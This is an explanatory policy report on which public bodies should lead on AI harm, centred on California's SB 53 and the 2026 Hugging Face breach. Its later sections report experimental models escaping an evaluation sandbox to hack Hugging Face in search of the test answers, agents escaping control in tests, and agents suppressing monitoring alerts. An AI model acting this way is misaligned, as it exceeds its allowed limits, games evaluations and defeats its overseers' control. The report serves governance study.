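# Who should lead on AI harm: emergency management, civil rights, consumer protection or sector regulators

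## The choice of a lead agency and how to judge it

A lead agency is the public body with primary responsibility for finding out when AI systems cause a class of harm, deciding whether anyone broke a rule, and acting, whether or not other bodies share that work. Governments have mostly given the role to existing institutions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 144 bodies with a part in governing general-purpose AI, only nine of which were dedicated AI regulators. About four in five of the 144 existed before they received their AI mandate. The existing bodies fall mainly into four groups: emergency management agencies, civil rights agencies, consumer protection authorities, and sector regulators, which oversee one industry or type of product. A fifth option is a new regulator for AI alone.

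The choice of lead agency matters because AI harms differ in who notices them and how fast someone has to act. For example, software that ranks job applicants may push older people to the bottom. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, so none of them can see the pattern. It becomes visible when someone with the legal power to demand the employer's records compares outcomes by age. That work takes months and needs discrimination lawyers more than machine-learning engineers.

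A chatbot that encourages a child to hurt herself is nearly the reverse case. Her parents can read what happened in the chat logs, and they need someone who can make the company change a product that other children are using now. Another case is an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that breaks into another company's computers, as in the 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The first response must come within hours to be useful, from people who can trace the intrusion and warn other targets.

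A report of the break-in would probably sit in a queue of complaints at a civil rights agency, and nobody at an emergency office would know how to test the hiring tool. Those mistakes are easy to avoid. Choosing a lead agency is harder when a legislature wants one body for all AI harm, or when a harm fits two bodies about equally well.

### What leading involves

People who argue about which agency should lead often have different work in mind, because leading can mean at least five jobs. The first is receiving information, such as incident reports from developers, complaints from the public and tips from employees. The second is setting standards, which usually takes rulemaking power, the legal authority to issue binding rules that fill in a statute. The third is investigating, which means demanding documents, interviewing people and testing the system. The fourth is punishing, through fines,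 orders or a lawsuit. The fifth is responding to an emergency, which means containing a harm that is still going on, often before anyone knows who is at fault. The hiring case involves almost no emergency work, but in the break-in that work comes first, and punishment may follow years later or never.

One body need not hold all five, and American legislators rarely write laws that way. According to figures in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of how US agencies make policy together, the average federal law delegates to almost three executive agencies. Congress often splits work so that the body judging a violation is impartial. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives the example of workplace safety, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration writes the standards and inspects workplaces, while a separate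 commission hears the cases against employers.

California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, also divides the work. The law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sends incident reports to the state's emergency office, lets only the attorney general sue for penalties, and has the Department of Technology recommend updates to the definitions. Asking which of the three leads makes little sense without first specifying the task. *NEPA, the ESA, and the Tradeoffs of Interagency Coordination* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) draws the same lesson from environmental law, arguing that policymakers should assess the allocation of authority function by function.

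Dividing the jobs risks leaving the body that learns of a problem without the power to act on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found no AI safety or evaluation institute with enforcement powers in any of its twenty jurisdictions. Governments set these institutes up to measure and advise, so even an alarming finding has no legal consequence unless another body acts on it. A division of labour therefore needs a rule for what happens after the receiving body learns of a problem, and legislators can easily forget to write one.

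### The candidates

An emergency management agency prepares for disasters and coordinates the response to them. Its staff are planners, logistics specialists and duty officers who know which hospital, utility or police force to call. Few of them will have read a model evaluation. They work through plans, exercises, warnings and round-the-clock contact with other agencies, and they don't normally fine companies. They have little to offer when harm builds up slowly, as in a run of rejected job applications. The main AI example is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to the California Governor's Office (2025), SB 53 creates a way for companies and the public to report potential critical safety incidents to Cal OES.

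A civil rights agency investigates unlawful discrimination and seeks remedies for its victims. It employs investigators, lawyers and sometimes statisticians who can show disparate impact. This is discrimination established by a practice's unequal effects on protected groups, without proof of intent. The agency can usually demand evidence, broker a settlement, and either sue or refer the case to someone who can. It does nearly all of this after the harm has happened, usually in response to an individual complaint. Relying on complaints is a problem in automated hiring, because a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

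Consumer protection authorities act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In the United States these are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general. Their mandate is the broadest of the existing candidates, since almost anything a company sells can be sold deceptively. Their staff are mostly litigators, with some economists and technologists. They too tend to act after the harm has happened, although an order or settlement can bind a company's conduct for years. The mandate is well suited to a chatbot sold to families, but much less suited to a break-in at another company that never bought the product.

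Sector regulators know their products best. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies AI-driven medical devices by how they could affect patient safety, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration focuses on the safety of autonomous vehicles. Such bodies employ engineers, doctors or bank examiners, and some of them, unlike any other existing candidate, can keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it is safe. Others rely more on recalls. The United Kingdom has built its whole approach on sector regulators and cross-cutting ones such as its data protection authority. The obvious gap is general-purpose systems, since a chatbot that gives medical, financial and romantic advice has no single sector. Al-Maamari also warns of fragmented enforcement in the United States and inconsistent coverage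 in Britain.

A dedicated AI regulator could in principle hold any mix of the five jobs, before harm and after it, and could hire for technical skill from the start. Like any new institution, however, it would start with no field staff, no past cases and no standing relationship with hospitals or police, and it would have only the powers its founding statute grants. Those powers are often weak. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* counted 31 bodies created specifically for AI, including regulators and institutes. Four had enforcement powers, and one of those existed only in a Kenyan bill.

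### Yardsticks

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores national AI policy on 25 criteria, one of which is the capacity of the responsible institutions. For that criterion, an evaluator scores four things from 1 to 5: whether an oversight body with a clear mandate exists, its independence and authority, its resources and expertise, and its coordination with other agencies. The second and third each combine two qualities, and an agency can have one without the other. It can have strong legal powers but no protection from political pressure, or a large budget but nobody who understands the technology. Scoring these qualities separately gives six measures.

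| Yardstick | Question to ask of a candidate | What earns the top score from Prabhakar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of mandate | Does the harm fall within the law this agency enforces? | A clear, primary mandate over all major areas of AI policy |
| Technical expertise | Can its staff test a hiring tool or read a model evaluation? | High-level specialists across fields, with plans to recruit, keep and train them |
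| Legal powers | Can it make rules, demand evidence and impose consequences? | Rulemaking, broad investigative powers and direct enforcement |
| Independence | Can a politician or a company stop a case? | Strong guarantees in structure or statute |
| Resources | Do money and staff match the workload? | Substantial, ring-fenced, long-term funding |
| Coordination | Does it have a working route to the other agencies involved? | Permanent machinery with its own leadership, budget and protocols for joint action |

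The scheme's scoring of mandate favours the fifth candidate. The top mark requires "a dedicated body" with a comprehensive remit, while clearly designating one existing agency can earn a 4, and relying on existing agencies without clearly expanding their mandate or resources gets a 2. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a single AI regulator works better than several older ones, because that preference is partly built into the scale. The default scope also leaves out state and local law, which contains many of the binding American rules. Prabhakar and colleagues state that they score what a policy provides on paper and do not estimate whether enforcement succeeds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), another comparison of countries, goes a little further by checking whether the regulator has issued any guidance, supervisory report or enforcement decision since 2024. That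 test is still easy to pass, but it does identify agencies that have done nothing.

Recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and legal powers of American federal agencies. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) discusses that ruling alongside two from 2024. *Jarkesy* moved certain civil-penalty cases from agencies' own tribunals to the courts, and *Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of the law. *Loper Bright* also affects mandate, because an agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI can no longer expect a judge to accept its interpretation. These rulings don't govern how states set up their own agencies. A state attorney general, who is usually elected,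 now has an independence from the White House that an FTC commissioner lacks.

### Two arguments from administrative law

Scholars of government agencies have disagreed for decades about whether to concentrate authority or spread it, and two of their arguments come up often in debates over AI.

Biber (2009) notes in *Too Many Things to Do* that every federal agency has several goals. Drawing on economics and political science, he predicts that an agency will systematically underperform on a goal when outsiders cannot easily measure progress on it and pursuing it interferes with a more measurable goal that the agency regards as primary. His main case study is the US Forest Service, which some observers accuse of favouring timber production, which is easy to count, over the conservation duties in the same statute. Staff loyalty and institutional habit make the imbalance hard to correct from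 inside. This seems to be an argument against giving responsibility for AI harm to an agency that has another main job.

This argument is weaker than it first appears, because it applies only when a goal is both hard to measure and in conflict with the agency's other work. Preventing an AI catastrophe is about as hard to measure as any goal could be, since success looks the same as nothing happening. Whether it conflicts with an agency's other work is less clear. Reading AI incident reports makes an emergency office worse at fighting wildfires only by using up money and managers' attention, which is a milder conflict than the one between cutting a forest down and conserving it. The argument applies more strongly to the FDA, which must keep unsafe products off the market and also get good ones to patients quickly. A dedicated AI regulator could face the same problem. If one law made it responsible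 for both hiring bias and catastrophic misuse, with a single budget, it could report how many bias complaints it closed each year but not how many catastrophes it averted, so the bias team would probably be the one to grow.

Biber's remedies have drawbacks. Legislators can take decisions back, split the agency, or force it to measure what it neglects. They can also have a second agency monitor the first, with the right to comment on its decisions or the power to block them. For instance, a civil rights agency might comment on a financial regulator's rules for lending software, or be able to veto them. Giving the second agency more power protects the neglected goal better but causes more delay and litigation.

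Freeman and Rossi are less worried about spreading authority across agencies. They think overlap is close to permanent, because congressional committees, agencies and their clients all defend the existing division of authority, and they doubt that merging agencies would help much. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than forty agencies after 2001, but disputes over who investigates drug trafficking continued. On their account, a merger can simply move disputes inside one agency. Overlap is also useful, because if one agency fails, another may catch the problem. They therefore emphasize designing the coordination between agencies, with tools that range from a clause under which an agency "may consult" another, through signed agreements and joint rules, to a requirement that every agency consent.

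Freeman and Rossi's own evidence suggests that signing agreements is not enough to make agencies coordinate. American food safety involved fifteen federal agencies and, by a newspaper's count in 2010, 71 agreements between them. Government auditors had nonetheless found "inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination, and inefficient use of resources" in 2008. Freeman and Rossi put much of their hope in the president, who can press federal agencies to cooperate, but that remedy is of limited use in AI law, where states do much of the work. Nobody has authority over both a state attorney general and the FTC, and few governors can give orders to an attorney general who won a separate election. Shah (2018) also objects, in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, that writing coordination into statute can blur who in the executive answers for the result.

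Shared authority can work when someone has both the power and a reason to make the agencies cooperate. It also has to suit the technology. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the European Union's way of allocating monitoring and enforcement, which legislators designed for conventional AI systems, can be ill-suited to AI agents.

### Rare catastrophes or everyday harms

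People who agree on all of this can still disagree about which harms should determine who oversees AI. SB 53 focuses on rare, very large harms. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. The law targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of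 its developer or user.

None of the three harms described earlier clearly qualifies, and the hiring tool plainly does not. The chatbot hurt one child, so its developer would have to report it only if its behaviour amounted to a loss of control that caused bodily injury, which would be hard to argue. If the break-in cost the victim $20 million and injured nobody, it would not qualify either, unless the model had deceived its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

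Those who would put catastrophe first can argue that agencies and decades of law already address discrimination and deception, whereas nobody was watching for an AI-assisted biological attack. An agency that waits for complaints would learn of such an attack too late, and no court order could undo it. People who hold this view would give the lead to whichever agency can take confidential reports and act fast.

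The opposing view is that the lead agency should focus on the people AI is harming now. An agency that handles cases every week stays in practice, while one that waits for a disaster may lose its staff and budget before one comes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* gives this view some support. Middle-power countries tend to regulate applications of AI more than the underlying models, and the paper treats this as a distinct design rather than a failed attempt at frontier regulation.

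Part of the disagreement is over a factual question, whether the weaknesses that harm one child or one job applicant would also contribute to a catastrophe. If they would, the agency that sees the small cases has the best early warning, and a separate catastrophe office would not have it. If catastrophes mostly have different causes, as the list in SB 53 suggests, an agency will learn little about them from long experience with complaints.

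## California's emergency office and the first frontier AI law

SB 53 was the first US state law aimed at AI catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It gives Cal OES a prominent but narrow role.

The law grew out of Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have created a state board for frontier models. Newsom then asked a group of experts for a policy with a firmer basis in evidence. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The report treats AI risk largely as a problem of information. Developers know far more than officials about what their models can do, much as tobacco companies once knew more than the public about smoking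 and cancer. The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risk and others check through independent evaluations, protected whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, quotes the report's reasoning about incidents. In other fields, governments learn from reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. The experts wanted reporting to be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, because the combination would produce the most evidence. SB 53 adopts that combination, but its definition of an incident excludes most near misses.

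### What a developer must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models, including developers below the $500 million revenue line. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its outputs), modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
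- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require that harm has already happened. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the state, the developer would not have to report it under this definition until someone got hurt. Only the deception category covers a near miss. State officials said the 2026 breach at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

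Suppose that on March 1 a developer's engineers discover that a model they use to write the company's own software has been hiding its activity from their monitoring system. The developer has to decide for itself whether this materially raises catastrophic risk. If it does, the developer has until March 16, 15 days after the discovery, to file a report with Cal OES. The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require logs or test results, although Cal OES could presumably request more on its form. Business groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, which the law partly addresses by letting the developer amend its report later.

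If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The law doesn't name Cal OES as the recipient of this notice. The 24-hour rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. So a developer that learns someone is about to use its stolen weights in an attack seems to have no 24-hour duty under SB 53 if nobody has been injured yet, though it may have duties under other laws.

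### Who sees the reports

Cal OES must review every incident report a developer files, but the law sets no deadline for the review. Cal OES or the attorney general may then send reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

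Nothing requires Cal OES to tell the attorney general about a report, even though only the attorney general can sue over a violation. A careful official would presumably do so anyway. SB 53's list of recipients omits local police, other AI developers and the victims of an attack, so it is unclear how much detail Cal OES could share with a company that needs a warning.

The reports, like those from whistleblowers, are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot use that law to obtain them. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they take certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or colleagues with power to investigate, but it does not list Cal OES among those recipients.

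Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it, and the public would otherwise hear little about the risks in that period. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs Cal OES in writing. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

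The public can also report incidents to Cal OES, but the office may choose whether to review these reports. Most people outside a company would struggle to tell whether an event fits the definition, so the office will probably receive many reports of ordinary chatbot failures and only an occasional valuable report.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a separate one about whistleblower reports. Because so few companies train models at this scale and the law defines incidents so narrowly, the incident report may cover only a handful of events, and it will be hard to say much about them without revealing which company was involved.

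Cal OES may also adopt regulations that let developers follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules. The federal reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and the document must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard complies with the state reporting rules by meeting it. If the developer falls short, it violates state law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that chose this route. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the standard stops meeting the conditions. The federal standard need not require developers to send any reports to California, so Cal OES could lose its own source of information by designating one.

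### What Cal OES cannot do, and what the attorney general can

SB 53 expressly gives Cal OES only one rulemaking power, which is to designate federal standards. The law does not authorize the office to set safety standards, demand documents, question employees, test a model, order a shutdown or fine anyone. If the developer in the March example decides that its model's behaviour did not materially raise catastrophic risk, Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to examine that decision. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed wider incident reporting and authority to order emergency shutdowns.

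The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own published safety framework. It is also liable for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty for one violation is small for these companies, about 0.2% of annual revenue for one just over the $500 million revenue line, though several violations could add up to more.

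These penalties cover concealment and broken commitments, but not the damage itself. A developer whose model contributed to a disaster would owe nothing under SB 53 if it had followed its framework, told the truth and reported on time, though victims could still sue under other laws. The penalties also don't apply to smaller frontier developers, which must report incidents but face no civil penalty under SB 53 if they don't.

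### How Cal OES got the job

Cal OES was a late choice. When the Assembly's privacy committee prepared for its hearing on July 16, 2025, the bill still required developers to report incidents to the attorney general. In his analysis for the committee, Bennett noted that a New York bill required reports within 72 hours, and asked whether the attorney general was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. The committee responded by having developers alert law enforcement first and report to the attorney general within 15 days. Bennett also worried that decision-makers would miss serious risks if only the attorney general saw the reports. His concern led to the annual summary and the power to share reports with other officials.

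According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Unfinished Business* (2025), the September 5 amendments assigned the incident reports to Cal OES. They also made many other changes to the bill. The Assembly passed it a week later.

| Provision | Bill in July 2025 | Law signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney general | Cal OES |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
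| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property loss | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published on the developer's website | Confidential summaries sent to Cal OES |
| Definition of a large developer | Attorney general can update it by regulation | Department of Technology recommends changes to the Legislature |
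| Independent audits | Required from 2030, under the committee's amendments | Not required |

The legislative analyses give no reason for the switch. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), which Bennett prepared for a hearing on September 11, lists thirteen significant changes to the bill, and moving the incident reports is not among them. It states only that the amendments give Cal OES the task. It also repeats the July passage about alerting law enforcement first, changing only the agency's name, so that police and similar authorities are now "better equipped to respond swiftly and effectively in ways OES may not be". This casts doubt on whether moving the reports to Cal OES would speed up the response, if that was the drafters' aim.

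There are at least two plausible explanations. One is industry pressure. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied against it. The September amendments also reduced the attorney general's role in other ways, by removing the office's power to update the bill's scope and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The other explanation is administrative. Once the bill replaced published risk assessments with confidential ones, the assessments had to go to an office that could keep sensitive information secure, and Cal OES already did security work. Both explanations could be true, but neither has direct support in the record.

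The amendments also moved the law away from the experts' report. The group had recommended independent evaluation, but the amendments removed the audits. It had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. SB 53 nonetheless reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

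### Does the work suit an emergency office?

The case for Cal OES starts with its existing role in emergencies. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) describes it as the state's leadership hub in all major emergencies, coordinating local, state and federal resources. It also oversees the State Threat Assessment System and the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state government's cybersecurity work. If an AI system helped someone release a pathogen or shut down a power grid, Cal OES would coordinate much of the response no matter who received the first report, and its contacts and round-the-clock staff would be valuable.

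But SB 53 makes little use of that advantage. Developers can send the urgent notice to the police and take up to 15 days to report to Cal OES. By then the emergency may be over, or Cal OES may have heard about it from responders. The office's remaining work is mostly to read technical accounts, spot patterns across companies, decide which reports matter and summarize them once a year. That analysis requires people who understand frontier models, and a 24-hour duty desk adds little to it.

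The argument from confidentiality is stronger. A company may write more frankly to an office that cannot sue it than to the attorney general, whose lawyers could use what it writes as evidence. Cal OES can forward reports to other state agencies, which weakens this effect but probably doesn't remove it. Business groups questioned whether the office could protect the risk summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries. Any recipient would have that problem, and Cal OES is probably better prepared than most because it has cybersecurity and threat-assessment units.

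Cal OES has much less experience regulating companies. Of the $3 billion in its proposed 2026–27 budget, $2.4 billion was for grants and disaster funding. Its other work includes planning, emergency response and public safety communications. An office that mostly helps cities and counties may find it awkward to press a powerful company about a vague report, especially without the legal power to demand a better one.

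Cal OES also has a discouraging record on a large technical project, moving California's 911 system from analog to internet-based technology. It expected to finish in 2022, but paused in late 2024 after reports of outages and lost or misrouted calls, and now aims for 2030. Legislative staff complained that its earlier updates had left out or understated significant problems. Replacing a telephone network is different from reading AI incident reports, so the project is weak evidence about how the office will handle SB 53. The complaint about its updates is more relevant to the annual report, because the Legislature will again depend on Cal OES for a candid account.

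The governor's budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, about 0.02% of the office's budget. Cal OES would have received three positions and $668,000 under a separate law on helping cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. The enacted sums may differ, since in March 2026 the subcommittee's staff recommended holding the proposals open.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee had earlier given a higher estimate for Cal OES, possibly millions of dollars a year, according to *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the Assembly's floor analysis. The committee expected the Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, to need at least a few hundred thousand dollars if it hired enforcement staff. The budget proposal would instead give the larger amount to the Department of Justice, with eight positions and $2.2 million.

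The most likely explanation is that the funding was based on the old version of the bill. When the attorney general was still to receive the reports, the department had asked for eight positions, at about $2 million a year, to run the reporting system as well as enforce the law. The reporting job then moved to Cal OES, but the proposed positions did not. The department may well need eight people for investigations and whistleblower reports. But two people at Cal OES is a very small team to run a secure reporting channel, read the quarterly summaries and prepare an annual report, and they would have little time to build technical expertise.

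Cal OES has some specialist knowledge. Michael Chen, who now works there, was at Oxford when he helped write a study of how to implement SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) published that study, *Trust but Verify*, with the Carnegie Endowment in November. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and argue that California's early choices, including how to sort information about incidents by urgency and importance, will shape how it manages AI risk for years. They also conclude that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that it needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

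Singer and colleagues say the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to check what companies tell them. Cal OES has only limited power to do this. It can compare a developer's incident report with the company's earlier risk summaries and public documents, but it cannot demand the underlying evidence. Good triage therefore depends heavily on knowing when to involve someone else. If the March report arrived, a specialist might recognize a familiar monitoring fault, or see a reason to call the attorney general and federal experts the same day. SB 53 leaves that judgment to Cal OES and sets no deadline for it.

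## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and who acted on it

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, about seven months after it took effect. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation, which measures how well a model can hack. The experimental models were in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face. According to KQED, the models had reasoned that the company might be storing the answers to the evaluation.

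*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the break-in to two models. California later said that about 700 agents were involved and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The counts of models and agents can both be right, because a developer can run many agents on one model at once. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and reported no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or hosted applications. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. There were no reports of physical injury.

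Hugging Face handled the emergency response itself, detecting the intrusion and shutting it down days before OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible. If a state duty officer had called OpenAI during the attack, the company wouldn't yet have known it was involved. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later.

### Why SB 53 required no report

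California officials said the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold. Under the law, a developer's loss of control of its model is reportable only if it causes "death or bodily injury". The breach looks like a clear case of lost control, but no injuries were reported. The category for model weights has the same condition, and in any case the intruders accessed datasets. The damage was also far below the scale of a catastrophic risk.

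The fourth category, deception of the developer, is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require any injury. The models did get around OpenAI's controls. The law excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, but that exclusion seems a poor fit here, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking and did not tell the models to leave the sandbox or attack a third party. It is less clear whether the models used deceptive techniques, rather than merely evading the controls, and whether the episode showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A developer could answer no to either question in good faith. A worried official could reasonably answer yes to the second, since a model that escapes and carries out a cyberattack without human direction has done, on a small scale, what the law is meant to prevent.

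The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the breach, because it also counted financial or property loss and Hugging Face presumably spent money on its investigation and repairs. Dropping those words fits poorly with the findings in SB 53, where the California Legislature called timely reporting essential so that authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

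### The attorneys general

With no report due to Cal OES, state attorneys general took the lead, starting outside California. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general announced a letter from 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The letter also told OpenAI to suspend the testing activities that had led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The letter has no legal force, but it is a sign that lawsuits may follow.

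Alabama went further on August 21, when Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena to investigate whether OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe had violated the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The investigation did not require a frontier AI law or a finding that the breach was a critical safety incident.

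California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into OpenAI by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico, notes that Bonta already had some leverage over the company. In 2025 his office had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring and signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. That leverage comes from OpenAI's history as a nonprofit, and Bonta would not have it over a developer that never needed his approval to restructure.

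Bonta's office served its own subpoena on September 30. It concerned a series of incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The office relied on its general power to investigate possible violations of state law, which does not depend on SB 53's definitions. Judging from the lawsuit that followed, it wanted a detailed account of every loss-of-control incident the company knew about.

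*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", consisting of blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the state and would continue to do so.

According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told the state during the investigation that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, but it had made only 27 of these cases public. Some of the difference may come from how the company defines an incident, but the public learned of the larger figure because an agency with legal powers had asked.

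Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceived the public and its users, violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also argues that the way OpenAI develops models is a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares, because it endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

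Consumer protection seemed a poor fit for the breach because Hugging Face had not bought the product. The nuisance claim avoids that problem because it does not require Hugging Face to have been a deceived customer. It is also the riskier of the two claims, because a judge would have to accept that a company's testing practices can interfere with rights shared by the public, even though the known damage from this breach was limited to a few datasets and some of OpenAI's own systems.

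The civil penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. Counting each misled user separately would make it much larger. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which would probably matter more than the penalties.

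Pusateri's main reply was that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a weak defence if OpenAI did mislead people, but it points to a real limit of regulating by lawsuit. An order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Meta, although both might change their practices in response.

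### A wider definition, and someone to investigate

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on August 21, the day of Alabama's subpoena. Constantin notes that the company had once opposed the law and was the first major lab to call for changes to it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require monitoring of them for serious incidents. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout model development.

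This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach because it does not require injury, but it is tailored quite closely to that one event. In early October, Boone reports, OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's proposed wording would apparently not have covered that episode, since no outsider's confidential information was at stake. SB 53's existing deception category might cover it, if the episode materially raised catastrophic risk. An amendment along OpenAI's lines would therefore need to add to the existing categories rather than replace them.

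OpenAI also notified authorities in the European Union, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation of an incident or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara published on September 18. The brief says that voluntary investigations of some recent incidents, including this one, taught useful lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open.

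Two of Kara's seven recommendations would widen what developers must report. The rules would cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The other five concern what happens around and after a report:

- independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its source
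- rules on which data developers must preserve
- a trial of safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly
- plans to fix failures, with checks that developers carry them out and share the lessons

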